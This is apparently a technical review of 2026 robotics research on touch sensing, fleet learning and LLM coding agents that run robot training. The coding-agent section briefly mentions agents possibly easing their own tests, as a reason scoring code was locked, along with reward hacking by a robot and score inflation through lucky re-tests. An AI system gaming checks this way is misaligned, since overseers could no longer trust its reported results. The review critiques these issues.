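Progress means the share of the line erased or of the 5 g scooped. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten attempts per task. Success fell to 30% when the marks had a different colour and shape, and to 20% when the oatmeal was darker. Two VLAs without sound succeeded at most 10% of the time under those conditions.

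Sound helps much less where vision already works well. Wei and colleagues also added recorded contact sounds to simulated tasks, playing one whenever the simulator detected a collision. On one set of tasks, the model with sound succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the best vision-only model.

### Learning about touch without labels

Demonstrations with touch data are scarce, so Higuera and colleagues first trained a network on touch alone. They collected 18.6 hours of data from Digit 360 fingertips. For 4.5 of those hours, a robot hand rummaged at random through a tray of LEGO bricks and marbles. For the rest, people tapped, slid and dropped objects with a hand-held gripper.

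The training was self-supervised, meaning the learning target came from the data itself. Two versions of the network process the same moment of contact. The "teacher" receives the whole signal, while the "student" receives only part of it, sometimes as little as 10%, and must produce a matching output. To do this, it has to learn how the parts of the signal are related. For example, a click in the microphones and a sudden change in the gel image can both mean that contact has just begun.

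After this training, the network, called Sparsh-X, could summarise touch signals but not control the robot. For the plug task, people therefore recorded 100 demonstrations, and a policy learned to copy them using the wrist camera and Sparsh-X's summaries. Starting with the plug already in its hand, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts (90%). The researchers reported that this was six times the rate with the camera alone, which implies a rate of about 15%. A policy that used the camera and gel images, without pretraining, reached about 55%.

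Pretraining helped when the policy used all four touch signals (images, sound, motion and pressure). When gel images were the only touch signal, a network trained from scratch on the plug task did better than the pretrained one. The gel images varied little between attempts, so a network trained only on that task could specialise in detecting small changes in them.

In a second test, the robot hand had to keep a cup-like object turning in its fingers. Its existing policy came from a simulator and used only joint readings. Higuera and colleagues ran this policy on the real hand and picked out 50 runs in which the object turned steadily for at least 30 seconds. They then trained an add-on that adjusted the policy according to touch. The add-on learned by imitating these successful runs rather than by earning a reward, and it reduced the object's vertical slipping by 90%. Training the old policy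 on the same runs without touch didn't have this effect, so the gain came from the touch data and not just from selecting good runs.

### Practising in a silent simulator

VibeAct uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, but nobody can accurately simulate the sound of a contact, which depends on the finger's material, the glue, the object's texture and the motors.

Mao and colleagues therefore left sound out of the simulator. Their policy receives three numbers per finger: whether a contact has just begun, whether the object is slipping, and how fast it is slipping. A simulator can calculate these directly. On the real hand, a separate network estimates them from the microphone signals.

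That network needed labelled recordings. People steered the real hand for almost seven hours while it touched and moved objects. The researchers then replayed the recorded movements in a simulated copy of the scene, which provided the contacts and slip speeds at each moment, so nobody had to label the sounds by hand. The policy learned from rewards that the researchers had written, without demonstrations.

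In simulation, the three numbers raised average success on eight tasks from 21.6% to 50.5%, with 300 attempts per task in each condition. The gains were largest for picking up a card (2.3% to 55.3%) and inserting a peg (12.3% to 63.3%). But the hand succeeded less often at turning a screwdriver with all three numbers (24.3%) than with only a signal of when contacts began (39.3%).

Without any further learning on the real hand, the policy averaged 65.0% success across three tasks, compared with 26.7% without the microphones. The microphones helped even though the network's estimates were rough. It recognised slipping well but often got the start of a contact wrong, and its error in slip speed averaged 4.7 mm/s, just under the 5 mm/s threshold the researchers used to count movement as slip.

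### Practising by touch on a real robot

Realistic touch signals can be demanding to simulate, and *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* gives this as a reason to practise on a real robot. One of the strongest examples from 2026 limits the number of attempts by starting with a policy that already does the task roughly right.

In *OmniTacTune*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 bare-handed human demonstrations of each task, using a camera and a hand-tracking headset. They used these to train a policy that relies on vision. They then put a gel sensor on the gripper of a real robot arm and kept the vision policy fixed while a residual policy learned to correct it by touch. The residual policy receives touch readings only during contact.

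For the first 12 minutes, the arm ran the vision policy unchanged. These attempts, mostly failures, trained the critic and adjusted the network that reads the gel images. After that, the residual policy began to practise, with the reward

$$r = \text{norm}\left(w_r r_{\text{reach}} + w_g r_{\text{grasp}} + w_f r_{\text{path}}\right) - w_s r_{\text{safety}}$$

where "norm" rescales the sum and the weights $w$ set the importance of each term. The camera supplies two of the terms: $r_{\text{reach}}$ for approaching the object and $r_{\text{path}}$ for moving it along a path predicted from the demonstrations. The gel supplies the other two. If its average dent is deep enough, $r_{\text{grasp}}$ is 1, which rewards a firm grip. If the dots on the gel shift too far, $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1, and the robot receives a large penalty and has to start again. A person marks each success.

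Yu and colleagues compared this with two versions of an earlier RL method, one using vision alone and one that also used touch but skipped the preparation of the critic. Each final policy had 20 attempts per task:

| Task | Before practice | RL with vision | RL with touch, unprepared critic | OmniTacTune | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a hole | 40% | 60% | 65% | 100% | 50 min |
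| Plug in a charger | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% | 40 min |
| Open a bottle cap with a tool | 5% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 60 min |
| Lever open a small box | 5% | 20% | 35% | 85% | 80 min |

Touch explains only part of the gain. Average success rose from 37.5% with vision alone to 52.5% with touch, even though the vision-only version had a prepared critic and the touch version didn't. Yu and colleagues credit the larger step, from 52.5% to 93.75%, to the early training of the critic and of the network that reads the gel images. The touch version with the unprepared critic also spent 12 minutes collecting data, but didn't use it to prepare its critic.

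The study also compared practice with extra teaching, which the work on FIND, the arm that chose its own tasks, did not do. Yu and colleagues spent 50 minutes, the same time as practice took, recording 40 more demonstrations of the peg task with touch data. Three types of policy trained on these reached success rates of 45% to 65%, while practice raised the same three types to between 75% and 90%. At least for this task, practice was more useful than the same time spent on extra teaching.

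People still had to reset the objects by hand. Repeated contact also wears out the hardware, and gel sensors are especially fragile.

Touch can also provide a more detailed reward. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained a network to estimate from touch readings how much of a task a robot had completed. The network learned to output 0.5 halfway through a successful recording and 0 at any point in a failed one. Adding this estimate to the usual reward raised a real robot arm's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. People had steered the arm in all the recordings, and the policy learned from a fixed set of stored attempts, so the robot learned by trial and error only in a loose sense.

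### Does dexterity depend on touch data?

Several companies hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work, without touch data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that this will fail. Brooks led a humanoid robot group at MIT and now works at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

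Brooks says that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers had already worked out how to capture the data in a form that preserves what people need. Speech recognition, for instance, usually begins by cutting sound into short frames and splitting them into frequency bands, using techniques that go back to telephone networks. No comparable technology exists for storing touch and playing it back.

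Human hands depend on touch. They have about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a person took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data".

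The match experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, since the person eventually lit the match using sight and the feeling in the rest of the hand. Contact microphones and gel cameras also avoid part of the problem by turning touch into sound and pictures, for which good methods already exist. For example, MicCheck's spectrogram is much like the ones used for speech. But these sensors record only a small part of what a hand feels.

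The strongest reply came three months later in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which reports that the company's robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. These tasks were among 15 household challenges proposed by Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, who chose some of them because they seemed to need a sense of force. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that the robots had no force sensors, and the magazine counts 11 of the 15 challenges as completed. A camera close to the fingers can show force indirectly, for example when a knife bends and squashes the bread.

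This is good evidence that robots can do many such tasks without touch sensors. It is weaker evidence that they can learn from videos of people, because these robots learned from demonstrations in which people steered them. The robots' average success rate was 52%, and Physical Intelligence calls the policies "often not consistent". Holson warns that a different table, lighting or sock might make them fail.

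Touch seems to matter most where a task needs precision and reliability. *ContactDP* (2026) tested how well robots insert three tightly fitting connectors. Success rates were 40% to 70% with vision, 87% to 93% with force readings added, and 96% to 100% with touch as well. But *PTLD* (2026) notes that robots guided by touch still mostly do simple, slow tasks such as inserting pegs, so touch sensors haven't produced general dexterity.

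Robots may also need less touch data than Brooks's argument suggests. OmniTacTune collected all of its practice data in 40 to 80 minutes per task. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose AI model without training it on robot data. The model turned 40 demonstrations into written advice and sample touch images, then consulted these while controlling a simulated arm. In 100 attempts at inserting a tube into a hole, touch raised its success rate from 31% to 99%.

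The effect was smaller in a similar test in *TacZero* (2026). The same model inserted a peg in 10 of 20 attempts without touch readings, 15 when it received them as numbers, and only 11 when they were overlaid on the image. In one set of attempts, each took almost six minutes on average, including four minutes of waiting for the model, so the system is far too slow to catch a slipping object.

Robots may even be able to work without touch sensors once training is over. In *PredTac*, Fan and Guo (2026) trained a network to predict touch readings from camera images and the robot's own movements. On three real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, a policy using predicted touch succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% using measured touch and 21.1% using vision alone. The images evidently contained much of the information the robot needed, but the network needed real touch recordings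 to learn how to extract it.

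## A fleet of 96 robots that pools its experience

The arm that practised with FIND made 456 attempts in six hours. In one working day, a fleet of 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone into its box, and a training program used these attempts to improve one policy that all the robots shared. In this kind of fleet learning, each robot can benefit from the others' experience.

A fleet also collects failures, and it isn't obvious how to learn from them. Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025) points out that a policy trained to copy everything it did before would repeat its mistakes. But discarding the failures would remove the record of where the policy goes wrong.

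### The robots and their tasks

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call their approach Collective Experience Learning. They work at Tsinghua University, the company Infinigence AI and AgiBot, which makes the two-armed robots in the study. All the learning took place on real robots.

The robots practised five tasks: putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. Packing takes two to three minutes and has ten steps, so an early mistake can make later steps fail. Each task had its own policy, which began as a VLA called π0.

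The policy runs on cloud computers. A robot sends its camera images and joint angles and gets back the next 30 actions, which cover one second. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and puts the objects back. The robot then uploads the recording, and the training program regularly sends out an updated policy. Nobody demonstrates or corrects anything at this stage.

### How failures decide what the policy practises

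The learning algorithm is called failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT). It has four steps:

1. **Sort the attempts.** Successful recordings go into a shared buffer. From a failed attempt, the program takes only a clip of up to three seconds. The clip ends a third of a second before the recording does, because the last frames may show what happened after the failure.
2. **Describe each moment.** The vision part of the VLA turns the camera images into a list of numbers, and the program adds the joint angles. Two moments count as similar if both the scene and the position of the arms are alike.
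3. **Find similar moments that went well.** The program searches every successful recording in the buffer for the stretch that best matches the clip.
4. **Train more on those moments.** It takes the ten closest matches, adds a second on either side and makes training draw on them more often.

The match in step 3 is the one with the lowest average distance

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\|z_i^{\text{fail}} - z_{p_i}^{\text{success}}\right\|$$

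where $M$ is the number of frames in the clip, each $z$ is the list of numbers for one frame, and $p_i$ is the frame of the successful recording that the program pairs with frame $i$ of the clip. From one pair to the next, $p_i$ can move forward by one or two frames. The program can therefore recognise the same movement even if the successful robot made it at half the speed.

In step 4, every one-second group of actions in the buffer has a weight $w$, and training picks groups in proportion to their weights. After each matched failure, the program updates them:

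$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + f$$

Here $f$ is the share of the group inside a retrieved stretch. A new group starts with a weight of 0.5. If a retrieved stretch covers all of it, its weight rises to 1.44, while the weight of a group that no stretch overlaps drops to 0.44. Training is then more than three times as likely to pick the retrieved group. The factor 0.88 reduces the influence of older failures, so after five more failures an old one counts about half as much as a new one.

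The policy learns by imitation, and it copies only actions from successful attempts, because a failed attempt doesn't contain the right action for the step that went wrong. Successful attempts also include all the easy steps, so FERT uses the failures to find which steps are hard. If one robot fails to get a plug into a socket, FERT gives the policy extra training on insertions that other robots got right.

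A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose a task consists of independent stages, and stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$. The whole task succeeds with probability

$$J = \prod_k (1-\phi_k)$$

In this model, the benefit of training on one successful example from stage $k$ is proportional to $\phi_k^2$. One factor of $\phi_k$ comes from an example changing the policy more at an unreliable stage, and the other from improvement at that stage doing more for the whole task. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time gives 16 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. The result holds only for a single small update, and real stages aren't independent.

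The best evidence that the matching matters comes from a test with 16 robots packing phones. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2%. Training with FERT raised it to 86.7%, but training evenly on all the recordings of the policy's own successes lowered it to 64.2%. FERT without the extra second on either side of each match did even worse, at 57.5%.

FERT has a weakness when an earlier mistake causes the failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that grasps the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later can't insert it. A clip of the last three seconds would show the insertion, so FERT would probably retrieve good insertions, though the robot needs practice at grasping.

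### Results on two new robots

The researchers tested each policy on two robots that had not been used in training, with 60 attempts on each. They also tested RL Token, which had sped up plugging in an Ethernet cable, and Recap, which came from Physical Intelligence. Both methods started with the same policy as FERT.

| Task | Robots training with FERT | Before | After FERT | RL Token | Recap | People steering the robot |
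|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

FERT did best on every task, but it also had far more data. For phone packing, RL Token practised on one robot for about 40 attempts, and Recap had a single round of training with 458 new attempts and the recordings from earlier stages. With 16 robots instead of 96, FERT reached 86.7%, hardly better than RL Token. RL Token relied on human corrections for about 40% of its practice, though, while FERT used none. The comparison shows that a large fleet can do without corrections at this stage, but not that FERT learns more from each attempt.

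The last column is a weak benchmark for human skill because the people were working by remote control. They also differed a great deal. At phone packing, the worst of the six operators succeeded 5 times out of 20, and the best two succeeded 19 times each.

### What 118 successes out of 120 can support

The 98.3% for phone packing means 118 successes in 120 attempts. The researchers calculate the uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

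$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 118/120$, the interval runs from 94.1% to 99.5%.

A packing line that makes 1,000 attempts a day, enough to keep two or three of these robots busy around the clock, would fail about 17 times a day at a 98.3% success rate. At the ends of the interval, it would fail 59 times or 5 times a day, and a business might need very different staffing for those two cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 fails, the researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive successful attempts.

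Even this interval overstates how reliably a new robot would succeed, because it treats all 120 attempts as independent. They came from only two robots, each of which succeeded 59 times. Robots of the same model can differ more than these two did. During the training run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs.

### Does a larger fleet learn more?

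The researchers repeated the training with fleets of different sizes. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a fleet six times as large collected about six times as much data.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
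| Phone charger | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Phone packing | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

The smallest fleet's success rate fell from start to finish on every task, although the drops for the flowers and the T-shirt are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match all the ways the policy fails.

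Success at phone packing rose with every increase in fleet size, but the last gains may be due to chance. If the policies from 64 and 96 robots were equally good, a gap as large as the measured one would still occur about 28% of the time.

A larger fleet provides both more data and more variety, and this experiment can't separate their effects. A single robot would need 96 working days to collect as much data as the full fleet did in one, and all of it would reflect the quirks of that robot's cameras and joints. An earlier stage of the project suggests that variety matters. When the policy learned from human corrections on just one robot, its success on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7% for the stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% for the charger. The researchers suspect the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

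Corrections from more robots helped only up to a point. For the stool, success was 80.0% with corrections from four or eight robots but 63.3% with 16, possibly because people couldn't watch that many robots closely. FERT avoids this limit because nobody has to take over during an attempt.

### Faults and lost time

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch, or about 660 robot-hours in total. In that time, 22 of the robots had 30 faults between them:

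- **Computing or network problems** caused 19. In one case, a lack of memory stopped four robots within two minutes, and they didn't return that day.
- **Hardware problems** with the base, joints, battery or sensors caused nine, on six robots. Half of these lasted eight minutes or less, but the longest took 72.
- **Robots that weren't ready**, for example because they were switched off, caused the other two.

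That is about one hardware fault per 73 robot-hours, or one roughly every nine days for a robot working eight hours a day. The researchers classified the faults by cause, but those categories don't show how often a part broke.

If we count faults that began together as one event, there was one every 22 minutes on average. Yet faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, because the system restarts just the affected robot. It also throws away any action the cloud computed before the fault, because the robot may have moved since.

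The researchers replayed the day's timings to estimate how many attempts the fleet would have completed under other designs. If the whole fleet had stopped for ten minutes at every fault, it would have completed 74% as many attempts as it actually did. If every policy update had waited for one attempt from each robot, the figure would have been 33%, mostly because of waiting for the slowest robot.

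### The human help that remains

FERT needs no new demonstrations or corrections, but it starts from a policy that people have already taught at length. The average success rate across the five tasks was 36.3% with demonstrations alone, 81.0% after corrections, and 97.3% after FERT. The corrections therefore added more percentage points than the fleet's own practice, although the last few points are usually the hardest to gain.

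For phone packing, a policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts. The correction stage then added 978 successful recordings, in which people were in control 58% of the time. If each recording lasted about three minutes, people steered for nearly 30 hours in total.

During the practice, people labelled and reset all 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and monitored the robots' safety. If each label and reset took 30 seconds, this work alone would have kept about 12 people busy. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and most of the others were probably waiting for a reset. An automatic judge like FIND's might take over the labelling, but people would still have to unpack the phones to reset the task.

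### Recap keeps the mistakes and marks them

$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, which does train the policy on failed attempts. Recap gives the policy labels that mark actions as good or bad.

To decide this, Recap uses a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images how many steps are left until the task is done. The robot gets a reward of −1 at each step, 0 for finishing and a large penalty for failing. The value $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, and very low if the attempt is likely to fail. The program then calculates the advantage of an action, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next 50 steps, or one second:

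$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V_{t+50} - V_t$$

Suppose the network estimates that 600 steps are left. If it estimates 500 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is $-50 - 500 + 600 = 50$, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it estimates 700, the advantage is −150. With the espresso machine, the value should drop as soon as the robot grasps the filter holder badly, so Recap can attribute the later failure to the grasp.

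Recap usually marks about the best 40% of actions in new attempts as "positive" and the rest as "negative". The policy receives this mark as an extra input during training and learns both kinds of action. When the robot works on its own, the mark is always "positive". Training can therefore use all the data, which helps a large model, while the policy learns to associate mistakes with the "negative" mark, which it no longer receives after training.

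People can also take over during an attempt, and Recap marks every correction as positive. This assumes that the person always acts well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently and can't do much to improve details such as speed, so they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes.

They tested Recap on real two-armed robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes:

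- **T-shirts and shorts.** Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%.
- **Boxes.** Each of two rounds had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Output fell after one round but had doubled by the end.
- **One specific mistake.** The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

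For espresso and the more varied laundry, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. People still labelled the attempts and reset the objects.

### Learning While Deploying trains a critic on the failures

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. Four tasks involved restocking a shop, and the other four were longer: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes.

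The system trains a critic on failures as well as successes to estimate how a small change to an action would affect its expected return. Training shifts the policy toward higher returns while keeping it close to a copy that learned from demonstrations.

A fleet's data is harder for the critic to learn from because the same situation can lead to very different results. If the buffer contains ten actions for a situation, seven with a value of 0.2 and three with a value of 0.9, their average is 0.41, which hides the good options. Wang and colleagues train a network to learn the whole spread of values, then take a high point in that spread as the estimate, here 0.9. They choose a lower point when the network's estimates are less certain, to limit the effect of chance overestimates. This method scored 0.91 on the long tasks, compared with 0.78 for a version that learned a single number.

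Human corrections go into the buffer like any other data, along with the attempt's final result. If a correction doesn't help, the critic can learn that, whereas Recap would still mark the correction as good.

The fleet practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, but the system had already learned from 652.5 hours of stored data. Demonstrations made up just over half of that data. Another 188 hours came from people steering the robots into failures and unusual situations so that the critic would recognise such cases.

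| Policy | Shop tasks, success rate | Long tasks, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 0.68 |
| Recap | 95% | 0.77 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 96% | 0.73 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 97% | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet practice | 99% | 0.91 |

Each step of a long task earns 1 point if it works, 0.5 if it needs a second try or has a small flaw, and 0 if it fails, so the scores for these tasks aren't success rates. If a task had six steps and each worked 91% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would get through all six only 57% of the time. The researchers report an overall average of 0.95, but it mixes these scores with success rates, so it can't be compared with FERT's 98.3%. They also note that their method doesn't explicitly take safety into account.

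The three methods differ most in what they do with mistakes and corrections:

| Method | What it does with failed attempts | What it does with human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| FERT | uses them to find successful moments worth more practice | uses them only to build the starting policy |
| Recap | trains on them, with each action marked as good or bad | always marks them as good |
| Learning While Deploying | trains a critic on them | treats them like any other data |

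Nobody has yet compared all three methods under equal conditions. Recap did worse than the new method in both of the later studies, but each study tested its own version of Recap. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gave it one round of training where Amin and colleagues had used two, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to learn eight tasks at once. Each policy was also tested only on tasks it had practised, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

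## AI coding agents that run the robot's training

The robots described so far practised on their own, but engineers still ran the training. When the A1 learned to earn reward by diving onto its head, people noticed and rewrote the reward. It took As and colleagues more than 100 training runs on real robots to find a recipe that worked.

In several projects from 2026, coding agents run the robots' training. A coding agent is a large language model that can write programs, run them, read the results and try again. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected eight of these agents to eight real two-armed robots and told the agents to raise the robots' success rates. The agents chose the training methods, edited the code and ran the experiments.

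### What people set up first

ENPIRE has four modules:

- **Environment** scores each attempt and puts the objects back.
- **Policy improvement** holds the training code, which the agents can change.
- **Rollout** runs a policy on the robots and records what happens.
- **Evolution** lets the agents study the results and share changes that worked.

People and agents build the environment module together for each task. People set limits on the robot's movements, and crossing one ends the attempt as a failure. They record a few minutes of successes and failures, and specify how accurate and how fast the scoring must be. An agent then writes a scoring program and tests it on the recordings. The program for threading a zip tie uses two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head, so that one misleading view can't earn a reward. The program for inserting a pin combines the camera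 image with the height of the robot's hand and the force on the hand.

The agent also writes a reset routine, with feedback from people. After trying to fit a graphics card into a computer, for example, the robot finds the card, pulls it out of its socket and carries it back. Each reset ends just before the hardest step, such as with the robot holding a pin over its hole, so the success rates for insertion leave out the earlier steps.

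The team then locks the scoring and reset code, so an agent can't improve its results by making the test easier. The training code that the agents start with already includes PLD, a reinforcement learning method that some of the same researchers published in 2025.

### One round of research

Each agent's instructions are to reach 100% success over 50 attempts in a row, to try different kinds of algorithm and to keep an eye on the other agents' work. A round goes roughly like this:

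1. The agent reads the logs, videos and rewards from earlier attempts, and sometimes looks up research papers.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what is going wrong and edits the training code.
3. It trains a new policy on the graphics processor next to its robot.
4. The robot tries out the policy, while the environment module scores and resets every attempt. Each experiment has its own folder, so the agent can tell which change led to which result.
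5. If the success rate goes up, the agent keeps the change and uploads it to a shared code repository, where the other agents can copy it.

The agent's commands don't need human approval. The gripper has a force limit to protect the hardware, so a badly aimed insertion stalls instead of breaking something. Xiao and colleagues mention no damage.

### A tree of 86 ideas

NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page maps one run of about three hours, in which a team of agents tried 86 ideas for inserting pins into 4 mm holes. Related ideas lie along the same branch, and curves between branches show where one agent took up another's idea. The page names five ideas that raised the team's score, which is the average of the best success rates its agents had reached:

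| Idea | Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning | 3.8 |
| 37 | Penalise the policy for straying from the demonstrations | 10.8 |
| 56 | Adjust the weight of that penalty | 0.4 |
| 66 | Halve the size of the training batches | 0.9 |
| 76 | Compensate for the robot's controller | 1.3 |

The search has the three ingredients of artificial evolution. Ideas vary, the agents keep those that score well, and new versions of the code inherit from old ones. But an agent reads the results before it proposes a change, so the variation isn't random. A good idea can also move from one branch to another.

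All five changes are standard techniques. RL Token, for example, has a similar penalty for actions that differ from its VLA's. In this run, the agents contributed by finding a combination of known methods that suited the task.

The score is noisy. In a summary chart on the same page, "re-evaluate" accounts for 12.5 points, more than any of the five ideas. If this means testing an existing policy again, luck or changed conditions raised the score more than any change to the training did. Because the chart shows each agent's best result so far, a lucky test raises the score permanently.

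### What "99% pass@8" measures

NVIDIA reports that the trained policies reach "a 99% pass@8 success rate". According to Xiao and colleagues, this is the chance that the robot completes the task within eight tries in a single run. The tries follow one another, so the robot can respond to what went wrong in the previous one.

A policy can reach 99% on this measure while failing more than half of its individual tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

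$$P = 1-(1-p)^8$$

and $p = 0.44$ is enough to make $P = 0.99$. Real tries aren't independent. The robot may correct its aim after a failure, or it may knock the object into a worse position, so the true single-try rate could be higher or lower than 44%.

Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is reasonable when the robot can try a pin again without doing harm, but less reassuring when it is cutting a zip tie, because a wrong cut may be permanent. The 99% isn't comparable with success rates from studies that count every try.

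A policy can also reach the target of 50 successes in a row by luck. One that succeeds 95% of the time passes this test about 8% of the time, so an agent that tests dozens of versions until one passes may stop at a lucky one.

### Which agents succeeded, and how many to use

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents, each running on its own company's language model: Codex (GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Kimi Code (K2.6). The task was Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In simulation, all three agents wrote programs that could do the task. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On real robots, two of the three failed. There, friction and the block's movements vary from one attempt to the next, which makes it harder to tell whether a change has helped.

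In a simplified version on a real robot, Codex reached its first success in 55 minutes when it could look at images directly. It took 72 minutes when it had to write code to extract information from the images instead. It took longest, 99 minutes, when it could question a separate vision model, because the repeated questions took time.

Using eight agents and eight robots instead of one of each cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than 90 minutes to about 40. But total robot time for Push-T rose from about 5 robot-hours to 16.

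Much of that robot time was idle, because a robot stands still while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model. In larger teams, each robot was active for a smaller share of the time because the agents spent longer summarising one another's work. The agents' use of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents but rose sharply with eight. A larger fleet finds a working policy sooner but uses many more tokens per policy.

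### Programs that become reusable skills

Most policies in this field are neural networks, but an agent can also write the policy as an ordinary program. The program calls ready-made functions that find objects, plan grasps and move the arm. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build a library of skills.

ASPIRE records the inputs and results of every function call, which helps the agent find the cause of a failure. In one simulated task, a robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The records showed that the navigation function kept rejecting the chosen stopping point because it was too close to the table. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching from several directions, and this worked.

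The agent then writes a library note describing the failure, when the solution applies and what to do, sometimes with code. ASPIRE accepts the note only after another agent has used it successfully on the same task. When repeated repairs fail, ASPIRE switches to an evolutionary search. The agent writes several different programs, tests them all and bases the next batch on the best three.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the records raised average success from 14% to 62% on simulated tasks with objects moved or instructions changed, and the search raised it to 72%. With newer models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the agent reached 96% to 99% on the same tasks without search, and search added at most two points. Search still helped with the hardest tasks. With Opus 5, it raised success at putting a mug in a microwave from 0% to 42%.

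To find out whether skills from simulation help on hardware, Lu and colleagues gave an agent three tasks on a real two-armed robot that differed from the simulated one. It wrote programs for each task with and without the matching library note:

| Task on the real robot | Success without → with note | Tokens used without → with note |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20/20 → 20/20 | 8.7 → 5.1 million |
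| Lift a drinks can | 13/20 → 19/20 | 62 → 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0/20 → 11/20 | 335 → 82 million |

The notes saved effort every time. But the researchers had picked three notes that matched the tasks, so the test doesn't show how well an agent on its own would find the right one. An agent's success also depends partly on which solution it happens to try first, and 20 trials of one finished program don't measure that.

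ASPIRE also learned on the real robot, by trying to solve a Rubik's Cube. The first episode ended after 51 minutes without a solution. The second succeeded in 39 minutes and the third in 77. Along the way, the agent wrote notes on how to hold the cube and recover from slips. Lu and colleagues report that the time per completed turn fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then 3.

Some of this fall may come from spreading fixed overhead over more turns, because the second episode involved only five turns and the third 25. If inspecting the cube and other overhead took 29.5 minutes per episode and each turn took 1.9 minutes, the second and third episodes would last 39 and 77 minutes even if the agent learned nothing between them. By the same calculation, the first episode, with three turns, should have taken 35 minutes, but it took longer, so the agent probably did learn something early on.

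### Practice in a simulator

In *GaP* (Graph-as-Policy; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents connect ready-made skills into a graph, a kind of flow chart that the robot then follows without a language model. The skill library started with 51 skills. The agents test the graph in a simulator, change it and reject any change that makes it slower or less reliable in 100 new trials.

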